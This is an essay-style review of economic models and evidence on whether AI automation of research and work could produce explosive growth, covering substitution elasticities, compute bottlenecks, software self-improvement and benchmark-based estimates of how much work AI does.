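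Small changes could push the loop strength from 0.95 to above 1. The calculation of 0.95 uses a capital share of 36 percent of income, but the settings printed in the March draft imply that capital ends up with 41 percent. At 41 percent, the loop strength would be about 1.1, so growth would eventually explode. But the explosion would be more than three hundred years away if growth starts at 2 percent, according to Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the timing.

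Growth is much faster in the computer version, starting at 4.2 percent, passing 6 percent by 2030 and approaching 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks. Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe a real economy.

This fastest scenario starts in 2020, and the American economy has not grown at 4 or 5 percent a year since then. If the scenario started in 2026 instead, the same forty years would put the explosion in the mid-2060s. Growth would reach Cotra's 20 to 30 percent only near the end, after machines had taken over almost all human work.

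Forty years is a long time for a loop in which each 1 percent of output returns more than 2 percent, since a simpler equation with the same loop strength and starting growth reaches infinity in 23 years. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links, the shrinking set of tasks that still need people, who improve at them slowly. In their simulations, growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear, so full automation and explosive growth arrive at about the same time.

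### Software that improves software

AI research might move much faster than research in general, because improved AI software can run on existing computers straight away and AI systems can do some of the research that produces it. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that researchers often model this self-improvement with differential equations, in which the speed of improvement depends on how capable the AI already is. He also points out that self-improvement could produce important gains without being explosive.

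Suppose that AI does all of the research on AI software, and that doubling the quality of that software doubles the research it does. Whether progress speeds up then depends on how many doublings of software quality each doubling of research produces. Say the first doubling of quality takes a year. If software were like ideas in general, a doubling of research would produce only 0.35 of a doubling in quality, and the next doubling would take about three and a half years. If it produced two doublings, the second would take eight and a half months and the third six, and infinitely many doublings would fit into the first three and a half years.

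*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. It concludes that software has probably improved faster, so the loop of AI improving AI could be strong enough to sustain itself. The first systems to fully automate AI development might then create dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power.

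The comparison measures research effort by the number of human researchers, but those researchers also had growing computing power for their experiments. If the extra computing power produced part of the progress, the estimate overstates the researchers' contribution, and a loop limited to a fixed stock of chips would be weaker than the historical record suggests.

The economic effect is a separate matter, since an AI could become a thousand times better at writing AI software without learning to lay bricks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (METR, 2026) uses simple models of how AI might accelerate AI research. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, wrote it with seven other economists. METR is interested in the models mainly for forecasting how capable AI systems will become, and getting from capability to GDP requires a further step.

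*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes that step and reaches a very different answer from Jones and Tonetti. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

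They reach this result by combining a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one field of research speeds up progress in others, with an economic one, in which higher output finances more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. This can therefore happen through feedback across several fields even when the feedback within any single field is too weak.

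This is the best argument that tenfold growth doesn't require automating nearly everything first. But Davidson and colleagues add the condition that automation of tasks must advance fast enough to keep bottlenecks from overturning the result. The 5 percent is therefore better read as enough to start an explosion than to sustain one. If automation outside software stayed at 5 percent and every task were essential, the other 95 percent would limit output, however good the software became.

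The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is then about how quickly a superb AI could spread into the rest of the economy. Korinek co-wrote both this paper and Anthropic's, so the same economist can get either result by allowing or excluding the feedback.

### Fast and slow industries

Even if AI made research ten times faster in many fields, the rest would still limit the growth of the whole economy. Bottlenecks within each field limit how much research can speed up. Bottlenecks also arise between industries, because an economy needs housing and health care as well as software.

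Suppose half of the economy's industries suddenly start improving by 20 percent a year while the other half continue at 2 percent. In the first year, the economy grows at about the average of the two rates, 11 percent. But as the fast industries' products get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them. If σ = 0.5 and workers and equipment can move freely, growth slows as follows.

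| Years after the change | Share of spending on the fast industries | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
| 10 | 31% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 16% | 5% |
| 30 | 8% | 3.4% |

The fast industries keep improving by 20 percent every year, but they contribute less and less to total growth. For the economy to stay at tenfold growth, the slow industries would have to speed up as well, and these are likely to be the hardest to automate.

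This kind of averaging also helps explain why growth has been steady despite a century of automation. According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that two effects can balance. Automation raises the share of income that goes to machines, while improvements in existing machines lower it by making their work cheaper. An economy can therefore keep automating for a long time without growing faster, while machines are still far from doing everything.

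### Could the slow simulations be missing something about AI?

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* extrapolates from a history in which no machine could do general office work. An online essay, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), argues that for this reason the paper won't persuade people who expect explosive growth. The essay responds to an earlier draft in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040, but most of its objections also apply to the draft of 29 March.

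One objection to Jones and Tonetti's model is that inventors would focus on the bottlenecks. In their model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. But once software is nearly free and plumbers are very expensive, inventing a robot plumber would be far more profitable than improving software. Directing research at such tasks would raise the percentage of remaining human work that machines take over each year, and that percentage largely determines growth.

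The incentive is surely real, but it doesn't guarantee results. Schools and hospitals have taken a growing share of spending for decades, which should have attracted plenty of inventors, yet teaching a class still takes about as many teachers as it used to. Millions of artificial researchers could change this. The objection is therefore strongest when combined with another in the same essay, that a single stock of ideas leaves no room for AI that improves AI.

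Another objection is that AI might change the research equation itself by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, making it easier to build new ideas on old ones. Suppose this cut β from 3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, to 2. The loop strength in their private business version would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for an explosion. The explosion would still take more than a century by their rough timing formula, because growth starts from only 2 percent. For it to happen within the next few decades, AI would have to speed up automation as well as research.

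The essay also proposes adding "digital workers" to the model as a third input, alongside people and ordinary machines, with a stock that grows as firms invest in AI. Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely at any task where machines are cheaper. Digital workers would therefore ease the main drag in the simulations, the slow growth of human labour, only if they were good at tasks that other machines can't do cheaply. That seems likely for office work but much less likely for the physical tasks that would remain.

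The last suggestion is that people and machines might do the bottleneck tasks together. In the simulations, either a machine or a person does each task alone, and people improve by 0.5 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti chose that figure by introspection, to fit the low historical estimates. A nurse with an AI that monitors every patient and writes all the notes might improve much faster than that for some years.

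People working with AI would raise growth and postpone the slowdown, but permanent tenfold growth would still be very hard to reach. If some essential tasks always need a person, the economy can grow by 20 or 30 percent a year in the long run only if people get that much better at those tasks every year. At 20 percent a year, one nurse would be doing the work of six of today's nurses after a decade.

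## How strong are the bottlenecks?

Most direct estimates of σ lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and two unrelated ones are almost exactly 0.5. But a study of American occupations puts it at 1.8, which would mean no bottlenecks. For AI research, the same data give either 2.6 or roughly zero, depending on how one counts experiments. None of these studies measures what happens when AI systems take over part of a team's work.

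I think σ is very probably below 1 for the enormous improvements that tenfold progress would involve. I'm much less certain how far below, and the difference matters a great deal. With unlimited λ, AI would have to automate 30 percent of human research tasks if σ is 2/3, but 70 percent if σ is 0.3.

### Research teams, firms and occupations

Benjamin Jones bases his main value for σ, 0.5, on a study of research teams. In 2019, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor fitted a formula like the one in his laboratory model to each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, using differences in team membership to work out how individual contributions combine. Jones reports that σ appeared to be below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. At that value, a team of two researchers who contribute 9 and 1 achieves 1.8, whereas simple averaging would give 5.

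The study is good evidence that research has bottlenecks, but it measures how well people make up for one another rather than how well tasks do. Two co-authors may each do some of the experiments and some of the writing. Strong researchers also tend to choose strong colleagues, so it is hard to separate their effects. Jones acknowledges that the study varied people and not machines, but he thinks the same method would apply to both.

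The other estimate of 0.5 comes from Danish firms. Humlum (2019), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, divided their employees into production workers, technical workers such as engineers, and everyone else, then examined how firms changed the mix when relative wages changed. If engineers become 10 percent more expensive relative to welders and σ is 0.5, a firm employs about 5 percent fewer engineers per welder. Because this drop is smaller than the wage increase, the firm spends a larger share of its wage bill on engineers.

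A firm might also pay its engineers more because they have become more productive, which would distort the comparison. Humlum dealt with this by using the previous year's wages and staffing, which cannot reflect unforeseen productivity changes. Using data from 1995 to 2015 on firms without industrial robots, he estimated σ at 0.493, with a standard error of 0.092. This implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.67.

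Humlum knew of no earlier estimate for the tasks that workers do inside firms, and later researchers have relied heavily on his. Anthropic's economists chose 0.5 because Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had assumed it in 2022, and that assumption goes back to Humlum. Economic models that use the same value may therefore all rely on one study of three broad groups of workers in Denmark.

Burstein, Morales and Vogel, in *Changes in Between-group Inequality*, found a very different result for the whole American economy. They used wage and employment data from 1984 to 2003 to estimate how spending shifts between 30 occupations when the cost of their output changes. The estimated elasticity is 1.81, with a 95 percent range of 1.10 to 2.52. It rises to 2.10 with separate time trends and falls to 1.70 with fewer groups of workers.

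Both results could be right, because an economy can adjust in ways that a single firm can't. When welders become expensive, a manufacturer that depends on them has to raise its prices, and customers may switch to a product that needs less welding. The economy then uses fewer welders even if no firm changes how it works. Humlum's 0.49 leaves out this switching between firms, while the American estimate includes it.

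The estimate from inside firms is probably the better guide for a laboratory, while the economy-wide estimate seems better suited to GDP. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, cheaper work would raise TFP by about 21 percent at σ = 1.81, compared with 13 percent at 0.5. But σ can't stay at 1.81 for arbitrarily large changes. If it did, infinitely abundant software would make the economy infinitely productive, even with no more food, housing or nurses.

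### An upper limit from machines and workers

Economists have much more evidence on how easily firms replace workers in general with machines in general. Jones and Tonetti use this evidence to set an upper limit on σ.

When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, a firm can cut back on tasks that need people or automate some of them. Studies of capital and labour measure the two responses together. In the task model, σ measures only the first response, so it must be lower than the combined figure.

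In 2022, Gechert and colleagues reviewed many such studies and argued for an average of 0.3. In 2021, Oberfield and Raval estimated 0.5 to 0.7, and in 2025, Young estimated 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti cite all three in support of their own value of 0.3.

That value is an assumption, not an estimate. If the right figure for capital and labour is 0.3, σ should be lower still, but if it is 0.7, σ could be 0.6. The evidence is also a weaker guide to the gap between that figure and σ than one might hope, because firms may take years to redesign their work around machines. A study that covers only short-term adjustments would miss much of that redesign, so its result would be close to σ itself.

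### Computers became cheap and their share of income fell

Computers offer a test with a much larger change in price. If σ is below 1, people should spend a smaller share of their income on something as it becomes cheaper. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American private business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has increased enormously. They write that this is exactly what we would expect if σ were below 1.

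The direction fits, but the fall is surprisingly small. Suppose computing has become a hundred times cheaper since 2000, relative to everything else. If computers had kept doing the same tasks, their share would have fallen from 4.3 percent to about 0.45 percent at σ = 0.5, and to 0.2 percent at σ = 0.3. On the same assumptions, the actual fall to 3.0 percent would imply a σ of about 0.92, a very weak bottleneck.

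The likely explanation is that computers took over new tasks, such as navigation, shopping and video calls, which raised their share of income while falling prices lowered it. The rise in the 1990s suggests that new uses can outweigh falling prices for years at a time. The figures therefore fit either a low σ with a rapid spread of computing or a σ close to 1 with a slower spread. They support the view that σ is below 1 but do not show whether it is 0.3 or 0.9.

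### Regressions, rockets and computer programs

Jones proposes a similar test for research, asking whether progress exploded when one important task became vastly easier. Inverting the matrix by hand for a single regression on a large data set would take him his whole life, but a computer does it in a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much.

This is persuasive evidence against a σ well above 1. It doesn't narrow the value much further, because making a task cheaper has a limited effect at any σ below 1 if the task takes a small share of the budget. If calculation accounted for 5 percent of research spending and then became free, progress would be at most 1.1 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and 1.7 times as fast at σ = 0.9. Even the larger increase might be hard to notice over several decades.

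Jones also uses the economist Michael Kremer's argument that a single failure can ruin a whole product, such as a rocket. This rules out values of σ above 1, which would let a surplus of one task make up for having none of another. But it doesn't rule out σ = 1, the geometric mean, which is also zero if any input is zero. Sensitivity to mistakes can therefore show that every task is essential, but not how quickly the gains from improving one task run out.

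Amdahl's law looks more precise. If a fraction p of a program's running time can be made k times as fast, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1−p) + p/k)

times as fast. Speeding up 90 percent of the work a hundredfold makes the program 9.2 times as fast, and the limit is 10. Jones cites the law as an example of the harmonic mean, or σ = 0.5.

However, the law implies even stronger bottlenecks if we compare it with his laboratory, which can move its budget between tasks. A processor can also move its time between steps, because when it finishes one early it starts the next. With time free to move, a σ of 0.5 would let the program become up to 100 times as fast. The limit is 10 because a program needs its steps in fixed proportions, which corresponds to a σ of 0.

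But Amdahl's law describes a fixed program, and programmers can change the program. If reading files from a disk takes most of the remaining time, they can store the data differently or avoid reading some of it. Research is even more flexible, since a scientist who can't get enough telescope time may be able to answer the question with old observations. So I would treat Amdahl's law as a description of the short run, not as evidence for a particular σ in science.

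### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

In AI research, people disagree most about whether clever researchers can manage with fewer or smaller experiments. If they can, AI could keep improving itself on existing chips. Otherwise, progress would slow until laboratories had more chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Using a method similar to Humlum's, they examined how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

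A 10 percent rise in relative wages came with about 28 percent more computing power per employee, an elasticity of 2.58. On this reading, the companies readily replaced researchers with chips when chips became cheaper, so they should be able to do the reverse when AI makes researchers cheap.

But over the same years, the companies' main models became far larger. A company may have bought more chips per researcher because each useful experiment needed more of them, not because chips were cheap. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, which measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as the price of each calculation fell. The elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable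 from zero. An elasticity near zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in almost fixed proportions.

The two versions disagree in every check that Whitfill and Wu report.

| Data or method | Researchers and computing power | Researchers and large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped | 2.64 | −0.13 |
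| DeepMind only, where wage data are best | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to predict company wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1. It is too close to 1 to show that researchers and chips are complements, though it suggests that the high estimates depend on how one prices computing. Another reason to doubt the 2.58 is that taking account of model size changes the result greatly, which should not happen if computing power were the right input.

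The estimates near zero have a serious weakness of their own. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, although the exercise is meant to show how companies respond when it does. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio varied much. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research.

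Whitfill and Wu conclude that AI could plausibly improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips if the elasticity, σ, is above 1, but not if it is below. This is mathematically right, because below 1 there is a limit to what even unlimited research labour can add, but that limit can be very high. If half of research spending goes on computing, unlimited labour with the same chips at most doubles the effective research effort at σ = 0.5, but could multiply it more than 300 times at σ = 0.89. For the next few years, it may therefore matter more whether σ is 0.9 or 0.1 than whether it is slightly above or below 1.

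AI systems might also find ways to do AI research with fewer chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists some possible ways, including better predictions from small experiments, software that lets experiments use less compute, and research that doesn't need experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company that can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the usual size can run a thousand times as many experiments. They treat the ability to learn from smaller models as fixed, but better researchers could improve it.

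Small experiments can also mislead. According to the same 2026 paper, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains with little. A laboratory that tested it only on small models might have underrated it.

Later work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements. It accepts that the computing needed for experiments could be a strong bottleneck, but leaves this to future research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and the computing needed to train and run models. It regards Whitfill and Wu's results as inconclusive.

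### From small changes to large ones

Applying any of these estimates to AI assumes that σ stays the same when the change is much larger than any in the data. The following table shows why this is a strong assumption. It gives total output, relative to the start, when one of two tasks that start out equally important becomes more abundant and the other stays fixed.

| σ | Twice as much of one task | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
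|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 1.81 | 1.45 | 4.2 | 28 |

Doubling one task raises output by 25 to 45 percent, depending on how strong the bottlenecks are, so a fairly small measurement error could hide the difference between strong bottlenecks and none. With a hundredfold increase, the results differ by a factor of 20. Wages for engineers and welders never differ by close to a hundredfold, so a study of Danish firms can't show how production would respond to changes of that size.

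σ could well be lower for large changes. A programming team with twice as much code to choose from may save some time on design, but after that, still more code doesn't help it decide what customers want. It could also be higher, since a huge change in prices gives people a reason to reorganise work that they would otherwise have left alone.

Elasticities tend to be higher over long periods because reorganising takes time. When firms in Humlum's data adopted robots, their spending on production workers fell by about 20 percent and spending on technical workers rose by about 30 percent. These changes took several years, so his main estimates of the robots' effects use outcomes four years after adoption.

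But not every reorganisation raises σ. If a firm gives welding to a robot, coverage rises in the task model but σ doesn't change. Raising both would count the robot twice. Reorganisations that eliminate a task are an exception. A company that replaces paper forms with a website no longer needs anyone to type in the answers, however expensive typists have become. Models with a fixed list of tasks can represent this only loosely, as a large rise in productivity at handling forms.

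Adachi (2023) used the prices of imported robots to estimate how easily they replace American workers, and found that robots substitute for people in production work more readily than capital equipment in general does. AI could be similar, in which case past estimates for capital and labour would understate how quickly it takes over tasks. But this is mainly a reason to expect higher task coverage rather than weaker bottlenecks, because a robot that replaces a welder does not make welding any less necessary.

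A single σ also hides differences between fields, since Ahmadpoor and Jones's median leaves room for higher and lower values in individual research fields. We shouldn't expect σ to be the same for the parts of a laboratory as for the industries of a whole economy, where people can buy something else.

### Measuring σ by experiment

Jones suggests using AI benchmarks to measure σ directly. A researcher would choose an outcome, list the tasks that lead to it, and measure how well people and AI systems do each one. The researcher would then vary the amount of work that goes into individual tasks and see how the outcome changes.

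He points to PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that already has much of the necessary detail. AI systems have to replicate 20 machine learning papers, divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system at the time managed 21 percent of them. This kind of score helps to measure coverage, but not σ, because adding up the completed tasks treats each one as a substitute for any other. Measuring σ would require giving some teams extra help with the code, others extra help with the experiments and others both, and then comparing the finished replications.

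It isn't clear that anyone has run these experiments. Those on computing power and researchers, at least, were still only proposals in 2026. Whitfill and Wu had announced plans for randomised trials in 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI companies could randomly vary how many researchers and how much experimental computing power each project gets. Since moving researchers around is expensive, they could instead vary the amount of AI labour, or ask research managers what they would do with more researchers or more computing power.

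Besides costing less, AI labour could allow a larger experiment. A company can't easily give a project a hundred times as many researchers, but it may be able to give it a hundred times as many AI agents, and a change that large would make different values of σ easy to tell apart. Software already provides a rough, uncontrolled version of this test, as AI has increased the amount of code people write by much more than the number of finished releases. A proper trial would hold the other inputs fixed for long enough to see the limit, then let some teams reorganise their work. Comparing those teams with the rest would show how much of a bottleneck lasts once people have had time to work around it.

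## How much work does AI do now, and how much does it gain?

In mid-2026, AI did or helped with about 1.4 percent of paid human work in the United States, if the starting values in Anthropic's growth model are right. It cut the cost of that work by a quarter to just over a third. By Hulten's theorem, total factor productivity (TFP) would then be about 0.3 percent higher than without AI, or roughly four months of ordinary TFP growth. An effect that small is very hard to see in national statistics.

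The 1.4 percent is the product of coverage (0.14) and the use share (0.10). For growth to reach 15 percent by 2030 in the model, that product would have to rise to 30 percent, doubling about every nine and a half months. The starting point is uncertain, though, because nobody measures coverage or the use share directly.

### Tasks that people already give to AI

The coverage figure is "observed exposure", a measure that Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic introduced in March 2026. They began with a database of the tasks in about 800 American occupations. A task counts if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for it often enough at work. Tasks get full weight if people hand them over to Claude entirely, and half weight if Claude only helps.

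Suppose an analyst spends 40 percent of the week on reports that people now mostly leave to Claude, 20 percent on data work that Claude helps with, and the rest in meetings. The analyst's exposure is 0.4 plus half of 0.2, or 0.5.

Computer programmers have the highest exposure, at 75 percent, and data entry workers are at 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, have zero exposure. Anthropic's economists report an average of 0.22 in cognitive occupations and 0.01 in all others, which gives 0.14 for the whole workforce.

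This probably underestimates what AI can do. The data are from late 2025 and cover only Claude. In computer and mathematical jobs, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but observed exposure is only 33 percent. Some of this gap has little to do with ability, because legal restrictions, specialised software and the need for a person to check the result can all delay adoption. For example, a language model could help a pharmacy authorise refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for this.

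The measure counts a task only once people use Claude for it, so it mixes coverage with use. If AI could really do 28 percent of human work and people used it as much as they do now, the use share would be 0.05 instead of 0.10. AI's current effect on the economy would be the same, but there would be much more room for growth from adoption alone.

### What AI can do when somebody tests it

Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving AI systems a fixed set of jobs and grading the results. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three benchmarks that use paid digital work.

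| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a person | Best score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks that experts devised for 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 real freelance projects, mostly design, video, audio and 3D work | 29 hours | 4% |

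For GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the score is the share of tasks on which human judges rated the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. By July, the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's model Fable 5 achieved it. The best system at the launch in October 2025 had managed 2.5 percent. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave a slightly higher early figure of 16.1 percent.)

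These scores do not measure coverage, and treating them as if they did gives very different results. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of American workers, so coverage would be 0.46 if AI could do 74 percent of their work, and 0.10 if it could do only 15.8 percent. The first figure is close to what Anthropic assumes for 2030 in its extreme scenario, and the second is below its starting value for 2026. The GDPval score is several months older, so the newest models would probably widen the gap.

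Task length doesn't seem to explain the difference in scores, although the freelance projects take people four times as long. Brand and Burnham thought length was part of the reason, along with AI's general weakness at images, video and other media. But in the July results, the Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, and if anything did slightly better. APEX-Agents is also evidence against length as the explanation, since its tasks are the shortest of the three but its best score was less than half of GDPval's.

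The kind of work seems to matter more. GDPval tasks usually call for a document or a spreadsheet, whereas many freelance projects require an AI to operate design software and keep a house looking the same from every angle. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that when the index launched, reviewers found amateurish quality in 46 percent of the failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 36 percent. In July, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

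Neither benchmark is a fair sample of office work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork and leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring or customer service. GDPval is closer to ordinary office work, but each task comes with clear instructions and all the files it needs. Employees often have to find out what their boss wants and which version of a spreadsheet is current. APEX-Agents includes irrelevant files and half-finished projects, which may be one reason AI scores lower on it, although its designers also deliberately made the tasks hard for AI.

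Some of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came from better working conditions. Early systems had an hour and a budget of $30 per project. By July they had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 (or $150 for Fable 5), and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the result. But the models clearly improved too. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 6.3 percent under similar conditions, compared with about 4 percent for Opus 4.5 after the testers had extended the time limit and added software.

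### Counting firms overstates use

In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. These firms tended to be large and employed 32 percent of workers. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) reports that the share giving this answer rose from 18 to 22 percent over eight months.

The Census counts a firm as a user even if only one person in marketing asks a chatbot for slogans, whereas the use share is based on individual contracts, emails and reports. Anthropic's economists therefore chose 0.10, well below any of the Census figures, but this is a judgement and they give no calculation for it.

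Even a use share of 0.10 could be too high. If firms that use AI employ 32 percent of workers, they would have to use it for about 31 percent of the work it suits to reach 0.10 overall. If they used it for only a tenth of that work, the use share would be 0.03, and AI would be involved in less than half a percent of all human work. But many people use AI at work without their employer's knowledge, and a survey of firms can easily miss them.

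The rise from 18 to 22 percent corresponds to doubling about every 28 months, roughly as fast as AI's share of human work grows in Anthropic's modest scenario. To match the extreme scenario, firms that already use AI would have to use it for far more of their work.

### Time saved in trials and in conversations

Estimates of the gain per task differ by a factor of about four. Anthropic's model starts with a log gain of 0.30 to 0.45, based on field trials and on firms at the frontier. But the company had earlier used real conversations with Claude to estimate a log gain of 1.6, which means a task takes 80 percent less time.

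Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) explains the larger number. Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and took 80 percent less time with it. The savings ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images to about 95 percent for compiling information from reports.

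The estimates leave out any work people do after the conversation ends, such as checking facts, correcting mistakes or starting again the next day. Suppose Claude cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes, the reported saving of 80 percent. Another 45 minutes of checking and correction would raise the total to 63 minutes and reduce the saving to 30 percent, or about 0.35 in logs, which is well within the range from field trials. Spending 45 minutes on checking would be a lot for a routine email but not for a legal memo.

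Claude's estimates of human working time could also be wrong. Anthropic tested them on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, not much worse than the developers' own 0.50. This is reassuring for comparing one task with another, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right on average, and Claude tended to guess too high. If professionals would have needed 60 minutes instead of 90, 18 minutes with Claude would save 70 percent of the time rather than 80.

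Another likely reason is that people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, whereas a trial usually measures everything a group of workers does in a particular job, including work that AI barely helps with. People also ask AI for things they would never have spent 90 minutes on. If someone gets a detailed holiday budget in five minutes but would otherwise have made a quick, rough one, AI saves almost no time.

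Anthropic lists time savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent from earlier randomised trials, along with some trials in which AI made people slower. In logs, the positive results range from 0.15 to 0.82. Some of these trials used older models, so the true gain may now be higher than the trials' average. For the whole economy, 0.30 to 0.45 still seems a more sensible range, because it accounts for more of the time people spend making AI's output usable.

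Forecasts depend heavily on the gain assumed. Anthropic calculated that if everyone adopted the AI of late 2025 over ten years, American labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year. That calculation used a gain of 1.6. With a gain of 0.35, the increase would be about 0.4 points.

### From a test score to coverage and cost

Researchers can also use the list of tasks that Jones would use to measure σ to convert benchmark results into coverage and cost advantage. For each task, they measure how many correct results a dollar buys from AI and from a person. AI's cost advantage, c, is the first number divided by the second. Coverage is the share of tasks that AI can do reliably with c of at least 1.

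The average cost advantage over those tasks is

C = [average of c^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Like λ, this average gives more weight to the tasks where AI does worst. If AI is 100 times as cost-effective as a person at one task and exactly as cost-effective at another, the ordinary average is 50.5, but at σ = 0.5 the formula gives only 3.3.

The Remote Labor Index shows why the cost per correct result matters. The average project cost the original client $633. If each attempt by Fable 5 used its full budget of $150, $1,000 would buy about 1.6 acceptable projects from freelancers and 1.05 from the AI. The AI's cost advantage would be 0.67, too low for anyone to use it. At $50 per attempt, the advantage would be 2. Both figures assume that the AI does equally well on cheap and expensive projects, and they leave out the cost of reviewing about six results to find an acceptable one.

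If a client knew in advance which projects Fable 5 could complete, the cost advantage on those projects would be more than fourfold, even at $150 each. Knowing when to trust AI can therefore save as much as making it several times cheaper.

AI is not yet good at making that judgement about its own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.3 percent. Even if the judge accepted every project that the humans did, nearly two thirds of the projects it accepted would be bad. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the model, which requires the same software skills that the AI worker lacked.

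PaperBench, a 2025 test of how well AI systems replicate machine learning papers, is a useful historical example because it also records how long people and AI systems took. The best system scored 21 percent. If that score meant that AI could do a fixed 21 percent of the work for free, a laboratory where people had done everything could replicate papers at most 1.6 times as fast at σ = 0.5.

Two systems with the same average success rate of 20% can have very different task coverage. One that always completes the same fifth of the tasks can take those over, while one that completes each task one time in five can't take over any unless its attempts are easy to check and repeat.

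Averages are even more misleading when a single error ruins the result. PaperBench has about 416 graded tasks per paper. A system that got each task right 99 percent of the time would have an excellent score, but it would complete a paper without any errors only about 1.5 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent accuracy per task, it would do so 66 percent of the time. Requiring no errors is too strict for real research, where many small errors do no harm and people correct other errors, but it is closer to what a bridge or a rocket requires.

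The same reasoning suggests that the Remote Labor Index understates how much AI can do with a person's help. A system that got 91 percent of steps right would finish only about 15 percent of 20-step projects without a mistake, but a freelancer who fixed the failed steps might still save a lot of time. Brand and Burnham expect that higher scores on all three benchmarks will change what professionals do before AI replaces whole jobs, with less time spent producing work and more spent delegating and checking it.

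### AI research at AI companies

AI probably does a larger share of research at AI companies than anywhere else. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervise the work that Claude "leads". Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution, so any tendency of these models to overrate AI's part would raise these figures.

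The 26 percent isn't directly comparable to the 53 percent that tenfold progress requires in Jones's model at σ = 0.5 with infinitely productive machines, because supervision is human work that the model would count separately. The figure also describes a single company, whose staff are unusually good at using AI and do most of their work on computers, so it is not a good estimate of coverage in medicine or materials science, let alone the whole economy.

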